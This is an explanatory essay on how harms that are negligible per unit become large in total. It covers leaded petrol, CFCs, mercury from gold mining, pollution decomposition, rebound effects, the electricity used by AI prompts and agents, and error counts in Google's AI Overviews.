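These numbers are less certain than their precision suggests. The figures for older people assume that blood lead followed petrol use before 1976 as it did afterwards. A blood test also cannot show where the lead came from, so paint, pipes and food cans probably caused some of the loss. But the estimate would have to be too high by a very large factor for the total to be negligible.

It is reasonable to ask whether 2.6 points matter to anybody. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a score below 70 is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability. If everyone loses the same number of points, the whole curve slides to the left:

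| Average IQ | Share below 70 | Share above 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 97.4 (2.6 points lower) | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 94.1 (5.9 points lower) | 5.4% | 0.8% |

The people who cross the line in the second row are those who would have scored between 70 and 72.6. No one of them would notice the loss of 2.6 points, and no doctor could attribute a particular child's score to petrol. Yet the share below 70 rises by about half, which in a population of 320 million is about 3.6 million people. The real losses were uneven, so this is an illustration rather than a count of cases. (Test publishers also reset the average to 100 from time to time, which hides a shift of this kind.)

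Researchers often described such small effects as "clinically insignificant". *Brain Tax* (Holtcamp, 2012), a report on work by the psychologist David Bellinger, observes that this is true of the individual child, but that a mild effect can add up to a substantial burden if it is common enough. Bellinger calculated the total IQ loss among young American children from a range of causes. Lead, methylmercury and organophosphate pesticides were the only environmental chemicals with enough data to include. Nobody could say whether the total loss from any others was large or small.

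The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the general problem in the 1980s. Suppose that 20,000 people in a city of a million have a 20 percent risk of some disease, and the other 980,000 have a 1 percent risk. The high-risk group produces 4,000 cases and the low-risk group produces 9,800. A doctor who finds and treats every high-risk patient will miss most of the cases. A measure that lowers everyone's risk could prevent more of them, but almost nobody who takes part would benefit personally. Rose called this the prevention paradox. It doesn't arise if the low-risk group's risk is small enough. At 0.3 percent, that group would produce only 2,940 cases, and the doctor's approach would reach most cases in the city.

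Treating only the children with severe lead poisoning would have left most of the IQ loss from lead unaddressed, although those children still needed treatment first. Screening programmes in the early 1970s found that 2 percent of American children had more than 80 µg/dL of lead in their blood. Even if each of them lost 30 IQ points, the total would be 600 points per 1,000 children. If the 80 percent with more than 10 µg/dL lost 7.4 points each, the total would be 5,920. The two percentages come from different surveys, and the screening programmes did not test a random sample, but the difference is large enough that the comparison would hold even with considerable error.

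A small number of refineries could fix the problem for every driver by changing the fuel. US regulators began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel. High blood lead can become much less common soon after the source is gone, although the losses children have already suffered are permanent. Shanghai began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, when 57.8 percent of its children had blood lead above 10 µg/dL. The figure fell to 25.7 percent a year later and 5.8 percent by 2006, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Other things were changing in Shanghai too, but few of them could have halved the figure in a year.

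### CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. Around 1930 chemists introduced CFCs, which were neither toxic nor flammable, and manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. No test in a kitchen or factory would have detected harm from a single unit. By the late 1980s the world was making about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, most of which would eventually escape.

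In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas went. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with much in the lower atmosphere, which is also why they seemed so safe. They therefore had to build up until they drifted into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that shields the surface from most of that light, in two steps:

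Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it, so a small amount of CFC can destroy a much larger amount of ozone.

Slow removal made this worse. The atmosphere loses only about 2 percent of its CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, each year. By the stock formula (S = e / d), if emissions held steady, the amount in the atmosphere would level off at 50 times the annual release. Molina and Rowland could therefore warn that damage would grow for decades, even if production stopped increasing.

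This was still a prediction when the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025) and when the United States banned most CFC spray cans a few years later. Models based on the theory suggested that the world would slowly lose several percent of its ozone. In 1985, however, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The theory was right that CFCs destroy ozone, but it had not predicted the most severe loss. Over Antarctica, ice clouds form in the extremely cold stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* reports that concentrations had crossed a threshold for these reactions by the early 1980s.

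The decisive measurements came in 1987, when researchers flew an aircraft into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol that September, before the results were published, and later strengthened it. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

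The stock of ozone-depleting substances in the atmosphere is falling much more slowly than production did. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic (79 years after the treaty), 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited on the same page. An executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

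The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of the trend. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reported that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds that kept the Antarctic air cold. A NASA-affiliated scientist estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it uses a method from climate science to separate the effect of declining chemicals from natural variation.

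After 2010, atmospheric monitoring also revealed new emissions of CFC-11, which somebody was making illegally. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that these emissions had probably had very little effect on the ozone hole up to then. If the gas had gone into foam, however, much more of it would leak out later, delaying the hole's recovery by about two years in one scenario.

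The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Its negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of this feedstock would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that these emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock chemicals and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade. The exemption relied on a low leak rate, but total emissions also depend on how much feedstock industry uses.

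### How the four cases compare

| Pollutant | Release per unit | Volume | Total release | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid gas | 0.69 tons per ton of soda | 140,000 tons of soda a year (Britain, 1852) | 96,000 tons a year without controls | Washing towers, then a new process |
| Mercury | About 0.06 grams per tonne of coal | 7.7 billion tonnes of coal (world, 2015) | About 470 tonnes a year | Filters and scrubbers, many built for other pollutants |
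| Lead | 2 to 3 grams per gallon of petrol | About 100 billion gallons a year (US, early 1970s) | Over 200,000 tonnes a year, before losses in the engine | Unleaded petrol |
| CFCs | Grams to kilograms per product | Billions of spray cans, plus refrigerators and foam | About a million tonnes made a year (world, late 1980s) | Substitute chemicals |

Industry reduced these pollutants by releasing less per unit, either by capturing the pollutant or by making the product another way, while people kept using soda ash, electricity, cars and refrigeration. Changing the product reduced releases more than capture did. A filter still lets through a fraction of the mercury from coal, and that amount grows as more coal is burned, whereas unleaded petrol adds almost no lead however far people drive.

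The cases differ most in how much warning people had. Acid gas killed trees within sight of the chimney, and Parliament acted while the industry was still growing. Lead had been in petrol for more than fifty years before Needleman's study, because the harm was visible only when researchers compared groups of children. Molina and Rowland predicted the harm from CFCs, so governments had a warning a decade before the ozone hole was discovered. They made the prediction by asking what happens to a gas that nothing removes, which no one could have learned from studying a single spray can.

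The longer a pollutant takes to disappear, the longer its harm lasts after a remedy. Acid gas stops doing new damage almost as soon as it stops escaping, and the share of Shanghai's children with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood fell by more than half in a year. The ozone layer, however, needs most of a century to recover. A mistake about a pollutant that clears quickly is therefore much easier to correct.

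These four pollutants are famous because their total harm turned out to be large. Industry has released many other substances in small amounts per unit, and some of them have probably remained harmless at every volume reached so far. The four cases show that a negligible harm can become serious, but not how often this happens.

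## Less harm per unit, more harm in total

Small operations can be harmful too, not only large ones such as soda works, power stations, oil refineries and chemical plants. Together, small gold mines put more mercury into the air than all the world's coal burning does.

### Small producers with a large total

The Minamata Convention defines artisanal and small-scale gold mining as mining by individuals or small enterprises with limited capital investment and production. Many of these miners mix crushed ore with mercury, which binds to the gold and forms a soft lump called an amalgam. They then heat the amalgam, often over an open flame, to evaporate the mercury and leave the gold behind.

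Artisanal and small-scale gold mining caused 38 percent of the world's mercury emissions to the air in 2015, nearly twice coal's share, according to a fact sheet by Zoï Environment Network (2024), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. The UN inventory put that year's total at about 2,220 tonnes, so the miners released roughly 840 tonnes. More recent publications agree on the ranking but give no new tonnage. *Artisanal and small-scale gold mining (ASGM)-derived mercury contamination in agricultural systems* (McLagan, Eboigbe and Strickman, 2025) calls small-scale mining the largest source of mercury emissions worldwide and attributes its rapid growth to rising demand for gold. The Minamata Convention's *Artisanal and small-scale gold mining* page ranks it first for emissions and releases. Global Issues' *As Global Demand for Gold Grows, UN Mercury Head Warns Toxic Fumes* (2026) more cautiously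 places it among the largest human sources.

About 15 million people work in these mines, in more than 80 countries. If 840 tonnes is divided equally among them, each miner accounts for 56 grams of mercury a year, which is less than a teaspoon. A power station that burns 4 million tonnes of coal a year, at the world average of 0.06 grams of mercury per tonne, releases 240 kilograms, about as much as 4,300 miners. Comparing one mine with one power station would give the wrong idea of which source is the greater concern.

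Labour and time limit how much one miner can produce, but they do not limit how many miners there are. If P is the number of producers and n is the volume of each, then

H = P × n × h

A high gold price can raise P quickly, because newcomers need little equipment. For mercury that travels through the air and ends up in fish, the total amount released matters, regardless of whether it comes from a thousand chimneys or a million small fires.

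The 840 tonnes is a rough estimate, since much of the trade is informal and nobody measures the vapour from each fire. If the true figure were half as large, coal would come first, but small-scale mining would still be a close second.

Small producers can also do more harm per unit than large ones. Unlike the small bakery, which had lower emissions per loaf, small-scale gold miners emit more mercury per gram of gold than large mines do. They produce at most about a fifth of the world's gold, but they use mercury to extract it, while large mines generally use cyanide, which is dangerous in other ways but adds no mercury. Exempting small producers from a rule may be sensible when the control equipment is expensive, as with bakery ovens, but exempting small-scale miners from a mercury rule would leave out the largest source. The Minamata Convention instead requires countries where these miners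 use mercury to reduce the practice and, where feasible, eliminate it.

### Volume, mix and harm per unit

Most economies make many products at once, some much dirtier than others. In 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, who were studying how a North American free-trade agreement might affect pollution, distinguished three reasons why total pollution changes. The scale effect comes from producing more of everything. The composition effect comes from a change in the mix of products. The technique effect comes from a change in the pollution per unit of each product. As an equation:

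H = N × (s₁ × h₁ + s₂ × h₂ + …)

Here s₁ is the first product's share of total volume and h₁ is its harm per unit. The sum in brackets is h, the average harm per unit.

Suppose a town makes 1,000 tonnes of cement a year, which gives off 10 kilograms of dust per tonne, and 1,000 tonnes of furniture, which gives off 1 kilogram per tonne. Total output then grows by half, with all of the growth in furniture, and new filters halve the dust per tonne from both products.

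| Change | Calculation | Dust (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 × 10 + 1,000 × 1 | 11,000 |
| Scale: half as much output again, same mix | 1,500 × 10 + 1,500 × 1 | 16,500 |
| Composition: all the growth is in furniture | 1,000 × 10 + 2,000 × 1 | 12,000 |
| Technique: filters halve the dust | 1,000 × 5 + 2,000 × 0.5 | 6,000 |

The size of each effect depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the filters came first, they would remove 5,500 kilograms instead of 6,000. The composition effect also needs checking, because the town may now be buying its extra cement from a neighbour, in which case some of the dust has only moved there.

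Total harm falls only if the average harm per unit, h, falls by a larger factor than volume grows. If volume doubles, h has to fall by more than half, and if volume grows tenfold, by more than 90 percent. If volume grows by 5 percent a year, h has to fall by more than 4.8 percent a year for as long as the growth lasts, because continued growth eventually offsets any single reduction.

American manufacturers have managed this for several air pollutants. In *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from US Manufacturing* (2009), the economist Arik Levinson found that their total emissions of these pollutants fell by about 60 percent over some thirty years while their output rose by 70 percent. Pollution per dollar of output therefore fell by about 76 percent. To find out why, Levinson calculated how much the industries would have emitted if each one's pollution per dollar of output had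 stayed at its base-year level. The calculated emissions reflect only changes in scale and composition, so the gap between them and actual emissions is the technique effect, which explained most of the decline.

Levinson also tested whether the United States had moved its dirty industries abroad. Imports of pollution-intensive goods grew, but this growth could explain at most about half of the composition effect, which was the smaller part of the improvement.

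Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker reached a similar result in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (2018), using data on individual products. Between 1990 and 2008, air pollution from US manufacturing fell by 60 percent although output grew substantially, mainly because factories emitted less in making the same products. Using an economic model, they estimated that stricter environmental regulation caused most of the decline and that trade and productivity played smaller roles. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the fall in emissions per product comes from the data.

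Both studies concern pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and fine particles, which a factory can often remove with a filter or avoid by changing fuel. The results show that output can grow without increasing pollution, but they are weaker evidence about carbon dioxide, which is much harder to filter out.

### When efficiency increases use

A filter makes a product slightly more expensive, so it gives nobody a reason to buy more. But greater efficiency can increase use, since a car that needs less fuel is cheaper to drive and its owner may drive farther.

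Suppose someone drives 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses 8 litres per 100 kilometres, or 800 litres in all, and replaces it with one that uses half as much. The expected saving is 400 litres. If the driver now covers 12,000 kilometres, the new car uses 480 litres and the actual saving is 320. Economists call the missing part the rebound effect:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

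Here the rebound is 20 percent. If the driver covered 22,000 kilometres, fuel use would rise to 880 litres and the rebound would be 120 percent. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that as steam engines came to need less coal for the same work, Britain put them to so many new uses that it burned more coal in total. A rebound of over 100 percent is therefore known as the Jevons paradox.

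A rise in total use after an improvement in efficiency does not prove that there was a rebound. Suppose that people were going to drive three times as far anyway because their incomes were rising. With the old cars, their fuel use would have tripled. With new cars that use half as much fuel per mile, it rises by only half. Efficiency has saved half the fuel they would have used, and the rebound is zero. To show a rebound, researchers have to compare what people did with what they would have done without the improvement.

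Researchers can make this comparison by following many households that receive the improvement at different times. Between 2009 and 2012, a Mexican government programme helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient models. Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler analysed electricity bills from across the country in *Cash for Coolers* (2014). Households that replaced a refrigerator used 8 percent less electricity, about a quarter of the saving predicted in earlier analyses. Households that replaced an air conditioner used more electricity than before.

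The air conditioner result is consistent with a rebound of over 100 percent, since people can easily use an air conditioner for longer when it is cheaper to run. The refrigerator result is less clear, because people rarely run a refrigerator for longer to take advantage of lower bills. Larger new models and optimistic forecasts are more likely explanations for that shortfall.

The size of a rebound depends on how much the improvement lowers the price and how strongly people respond. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of a service, halving electricity use lowers the total cost by only 5 percent, and the rebound will usually be small. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that energy also costs much less than hardware in AI. But a better chip or a smaller model tends to save hardware time as well as electricity, so the price can fall much further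 than it would from the electricity savings alone.

### The electricity in a text prompt

Google's 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* reported that the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's chatbot, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. A 10-watt light bulb uses that much in under a minute and a half. A year earlier, the median prompt had used 33 times as much.

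The same prompt consumed 0.26 millilitres of water for cooling, about five drops. Ten billion such prompts a day would consume 2.6 million litres, roughly an Olympic swimming pool. Whether that matters depends largely on where the data centres are, since a dry district may struggle to supply the water. These figures exclude the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

Independent estimates of electricity use per query are close to Google's. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query for the largest models, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They conclude that some well-known earlier figures were 4 to 20 times too high because those figures did not reflect how efficiently companies run these systems at scale. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word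 message to a free chatbot is about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, an average American household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1 percent.

These numbers can help a user decide whether to feel guilty about asking a question. They are less useful for calculating a total, because N × h needs the mean and Google's figure is a median. If nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and a tenth uses 10 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the mean is about 1.2 Wh, five times as high.

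Long queries have just this effect. Some models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Oviedo and colleagues estimate that such queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. Suppose a long query uses 3.9 Wh. A thousand ordinary queries at 0.31 Wh use 310 Wh. If 100 of the thousand are long, the total is

900 × 0.31 + 100 × 3.9 = 669 Wh

Electricity use has more than doubled only because the mix of queries has changed. The number of queries is the same, and neither kind has become less efficient. When a tenth of queries are long, the total doubles if a long query uses 11 times as much electricity as an ordinary one. Oviedo and colleagues likewise warn that total energy use can more than double when 10 percent of queries are long, though they also think that better models, software and hardware could together cut it by a factor of 8 to 20.

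Even at enormous volume, simple text queries account for little of the electricity that data centres use. The International Energy Agency calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) a year. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 485 TWh that all the world's data centres used in 2025. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie sets out the arithmetic in *How much electricity does AI consume?* Ten billion queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, use 3.65 TWh a year.

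Ritchie then compares this with the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Text queries on that scale would account for about 2 percent of that electricity. The IEA's total is fairly reliable, because the agency calculates it from server shipments and the power the servers draw. But the companies do not publish what the servers do, so nobody outside them can fully account for the other 98 percent.

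Training explains part of the gap. By one report, the final training run for Grok 4, a large model from 2025, used 0.31 TWh, which is too little to explain the gap by itself. But Ostrovsky adds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. Making videos also takes far more energy than writing text. Ritchie suspects that the largest use may be AI that people don't knowingly ask for, in search results, social media feeds, advertising and translation.

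### Why prompts are the wrong unit for agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the mistakes. One typed instruction can set off dozens of model calls, each of which processes a long text and produces a new one.

In the summer of 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather measured eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and described the results in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. His best estimate is that this took 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The same number of median chatbot prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh in total.

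The text that Hausfather read made up 0.4 percent of the tokens. About 96 percent came from the agent rereading its own record of the work at every step. Rereading stored text takes less energy than processing new text, but Anthropic has not published how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes a tenth as much, the ratio of the prices the company charges, and tried 1 percent and 25 percent as limits. He also ran the token counts through three published methods, which gave estimates from 70 to 330 kWh.

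The token counts are exact, so the uncertainty is mainly in the energy per token. A larger question is how typical Hausfather is, since he says he uses these tools more than most people. His median session took about 600 Wh, whereas another programmer, Simon Couch, estimated 41 Wh for a median session with far fewer calls. A white paper from the software company Watershed gives 50 to 500 Wh for an agent task with 5 to 50 model calls. Ritchie starts with a test that measured 50 Wh in the chips alone and doubles that figure to 100 Wh to allow for cooling and other equipment.

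| Task | Electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 Wh | Google |
| Median query to a very large model | 0.31 Wh | Oviedo and colleagues |
| 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky |
| Agent task with extended reasoning | About 100 Wh | Ritchie |
| Agent prompt from one heavy user | About 150 Wh (60 to 290) | Skeptical Science |

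At 150 Wh each, 67 million agent prompts use as much electricity as ten billion text queries at 1 Wh each, yet they would make up less than 1 percent of the combined prompt count. The count also misses work that nobody prompted, such as an agent that runs every night on a schedule. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips instead of the distance.

Tokens or model calls are better units, but the energy each one uses still varies. A reread token uses less than a new one, and a call with a long record uses more than a call with a short one. Measuring the electricity that enters the building is a safer way to find the total.

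An agent prompt may also do much more for the user than a chatbot answer. A laptop draws about 50 watts, so 150 Wh would run one for three hours. If an agent does three hours of a person's laptop work in a few minutes and the laptop stays off for those three hours, the electricity roughly cancels out, but not if the person spends the time starting more agents. Hausfather's habit would use about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year, a tenth of what an average American household uses, and produce greenhouse gas emissions equal to about 2 percent of an average American's.

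### Growth in AI's total electricity use

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year. Yet electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. If the tenfold fall had applied to everything these centres did, their work, weighted by how demanding it was, would have had to grow fifteenfold. The main AI companies reported about three times as many active users, so more use per person and heavier tasks such as video and agents would have had to account for the remaining factor of five. The true growth in work was probably smaller, because the steepest savings were in answering simple prompts and much of the electricity went to other things. Even so, growth in use and the shift to heavier tasks together clearly outweighed the efficiency gains.

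Hausfather calls this the Jevons paradox. He argues that if efficiency gains were going to reduce AI's energy use, the 150-fold improvement in AI chips since 2016 would have done so already. The figures show that energy use grew despite the efficiency gains, but not that the gains caused the growth. AI models also became much more capable over the same years, and people may have used them more for that reason. Ostrovsky offers some support for this explanation, noting that larger models have outweighed the savings and attracted more customers. The two causes are hard to separate because cheaper computing helped make the larger models affordable.

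Hausfather also estimates that his eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on hardware from 2020, compared with 170 kWh on current chips. The saving is 780 kWh only if he would have done the same work on the old hardware. At several times the cost, he might have done much less or not used an agent at all, and calculating the rebound requires knowing how much less.

A price change for an unchanged model would be better evidence. Suppose a company finds a way to run a model on half the electricity and halves the price for a random half of its business customers. If those customers use 30 percent more tokens than the others, their electricity use is 35 percent lower than it would have been, and the rebound is 30 percent. If they use more than twice as many tokens as the others, the rebound exceeds 100 percent. AI companies have the billing records for such a comparison. The comparison would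 not cover people on flat monthly subscriptions, who pay nothing extra for another prompt, or new products that become possible only when computing is cheap.

According to Eric Masanet and colleagues in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), the amount of computing work in the world's data centres grew by about 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6 percent. Electricity use per unit of work therefore fell by about 84 percent. Part of this drop came from moving work out of small, inefficient server rooms into very large data centres, so in this case large-scale production did less harm per unit.

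Recent growth has been faster. Electricity use by all data centres rose by 17 percent in 2025, while total world use rose by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. In April 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its latest projection, from November, is about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

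Most of the growth comes from AI. In the April projection, electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples from 155 TWh to about 465 TWh by 2030. That increase of about 310 TWh is two thirds of the 465 TWh increase for all data centres. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026), a report on the November projection, puts AI's share at about three quarters. Both shares are approximate because ordinary data centres also run some AI and the boundary between the two kinds is not always clear.

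The effects of data centres vary widely by place. According to Ritchie, data centres use about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but 5 percent in the United States and more than 20 percent in Ireland. Because each grid has a limited capacity, a data centre that adds little strain in one place may overload the network in another. Air pollution can also be local. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI installed gas turbines to power a data centre without waiting for a grid connection. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found a sharp rise nearby in nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease.

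The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030 and their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70 percent (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Emissions per kilowatt-hour would therefore fall by about 15 percent, but they would have to fall by half to keep total emissions level. A cut that large is technically possible, since Hausfather estimates that largely clean power would cut the emissions from his own AI use by about 90 percent. But the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 percent of the electricity for large data centres in the United States in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the energy for AI data centres in China.

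## Small error rates in AI systems with very many users

Nobody counts the mistakes in an AI's answers the way a company can meter the electricity it uses. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) predicted that as AI spread into all areas of life, it would make millions of mistakes, each small but together massive. Carlini expects employers to give AI jobs that it does badly, because it is cheap and works at any hour. A model given a job that is too hard tends to carry on and fail without warning, where a person would usually ask for help. Landlords and employers already use AI to screen applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected.

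Carlini worries more about a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people than about a single failure that costs billions, which companies will probably guard against. The spread-out harm would be roughly three dollars each, too little for most people to complain about. The essay gives no error rate or cost per error, so the prediction needs testing on a product for which somebody has measured at least one of them.

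### Wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini model writes and that appear above Google's search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often they are wrong. Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 difficult factual questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 85 percent in October 2025 to 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, concluded that because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

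Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. An error rate of 10 percent therefore gives 57 million errors an hour, but only if every search shows an Overview. The full calculation is

errors = searches × share with an Overview × error rate

In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) estimated 225 billion errors a year by assuming that half of all searches show an AI Overview. The true share may be much lower. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026, and 13.7 percent returned an Overview.

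| Share of searches with an Overview | Errors a year, at a 9% error rate | Errors an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 51 million |
| 50% (Chandler) | 225 billion | 26 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 62 billion | 7 million |

Overviews appeared for 64.7 percent of the searches that Xu and colleagues classed as questions and 9.5 percent of the others. At those rates, Chandler's assumption would hold only if about 73 percent of all searches were questions. But more than half of the trending searches were about sport, so Overviews could appear for well over 13.7 percent of ordinary searches.

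The error rate is also doubtful. With several thousand questions, chance would shift the result by only about one percentage point, but a large sample doesn't help if the questions are the wrong kind. A Google spokesperson said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that on a version Google has fact-checked, Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of their SimpleQA results. This addresses the objection about wrong answers, but the fact-checked version consists of about a quarter of the original questions, so it is no closer to what people search for.

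Many people use Google only to reach a website they already know, and many real questions are easier than SimpleQA's. Oumi repeated a search several times if no Overview appeared, so it may have included questions for which Google often shows no Overview. It also left out Overviews whose cited passages it could not retrieve. Either choice could have made the measured error rate too high or too low. Oumi checked only the answer to the question, so the 9 percent excludes mistakes elsewhere in the Overview.

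If 13.7 percent of searches show an Overview and the error rate in ordinary use is only 2 percent, Google would still give about 1.6 million wrong answers an hour. At this volume, almost any error rate produces an enormous number of errors, so the number alone is poor evidence that the product is unusually bad.

It is also poor evidence of harm. In one of the errors Oumi found, the Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. Most readers would lose nothing by believing that, whereas a wrong drug dose could kill someone. The harm depends on how many people believe a wrong answer and what they do as a result, and Oumi measured neither.

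The count is more useful for judging how much an improvement matters. Between October and February the error rate fell from 15 to 9 percent, which prevents 150 billion wrong answers a year if half of all searches show an Overview. A single change of model brought this improvement to every user, much as the switch to unleaded petrol reached every driver.

### The comparison with ordinary search

Without Overviews, people would have relied on ordinary search results, some of which are also wrong. The number of errors that Overviews add is therefore

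added errors = Overviews × (error rate with them − error rate without them)

At Chandler's figure of 2.5 trillion Overviews a year and an error rate of 9 percent, Overviews add 50 billion errors a year if ordinary results would have left people with a wrong answer 7 percent of the time, but prevent 75 billion if that rate is 12 percent. Oumi's test cannot show which is true.

Sometimes the ordinary search result is clearly better than the AI Overview. When a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, he was shown an Overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news article about it. Readers may miss such corrections, because Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent in a randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite.

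*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compares AI overviews with search engines on yes/no questions in Chinese. When the overviews gave a definite answer, they were not clearly more accurate than the search engines. They were right more than 82 percent of the time when the correct answer was yes, but less than 60 percent when it was no. These results may not carry over to other languages or to open questions.

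Two later tests of Google's Overviews compared their sources with those of ordinary search, but did not compare the accuracy of the answers. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that, for health questions, Overviews cited slightly less credible sources than ordinary search. Both tests also measured how often Overviews fail, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

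| Test | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, difficult factual questions | Wrong answer to the question | 9% of Overviews |
| Oumi, same questions | Wrong answer, or any claim that the cited sources do not support | 61% of Overviews |
| Xu and colleagues, trending searches | Cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues, same searches | Cited pages contradict the claim, conflict over it or do not support it | 11.0% of claims |
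| Agnoli and colleagues, health questions with a known pitfall | Overview contains an error that doctors had specifically warned against | 22.2% of Overviews |
| Agnoli and colleagues, emergencies | Overview does not refer the user to care urgently enough | 5.1% of Overviews |

Xu and colleagues' rates look low partly because they are per claim, and an Overview contains about 13 claims. If each claim had a 2.7 percent chance of contradicting its source, independently of the others, about 30 percent of Overviews would contain at least one contradiction. Errors probably cluster in some Overviews, which would make the share lower. A contradiction can also be minor. For example, one Overview said the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, when its sources said it loops around the Moon without entering orbit.

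An unsupported claim may still be true. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest.

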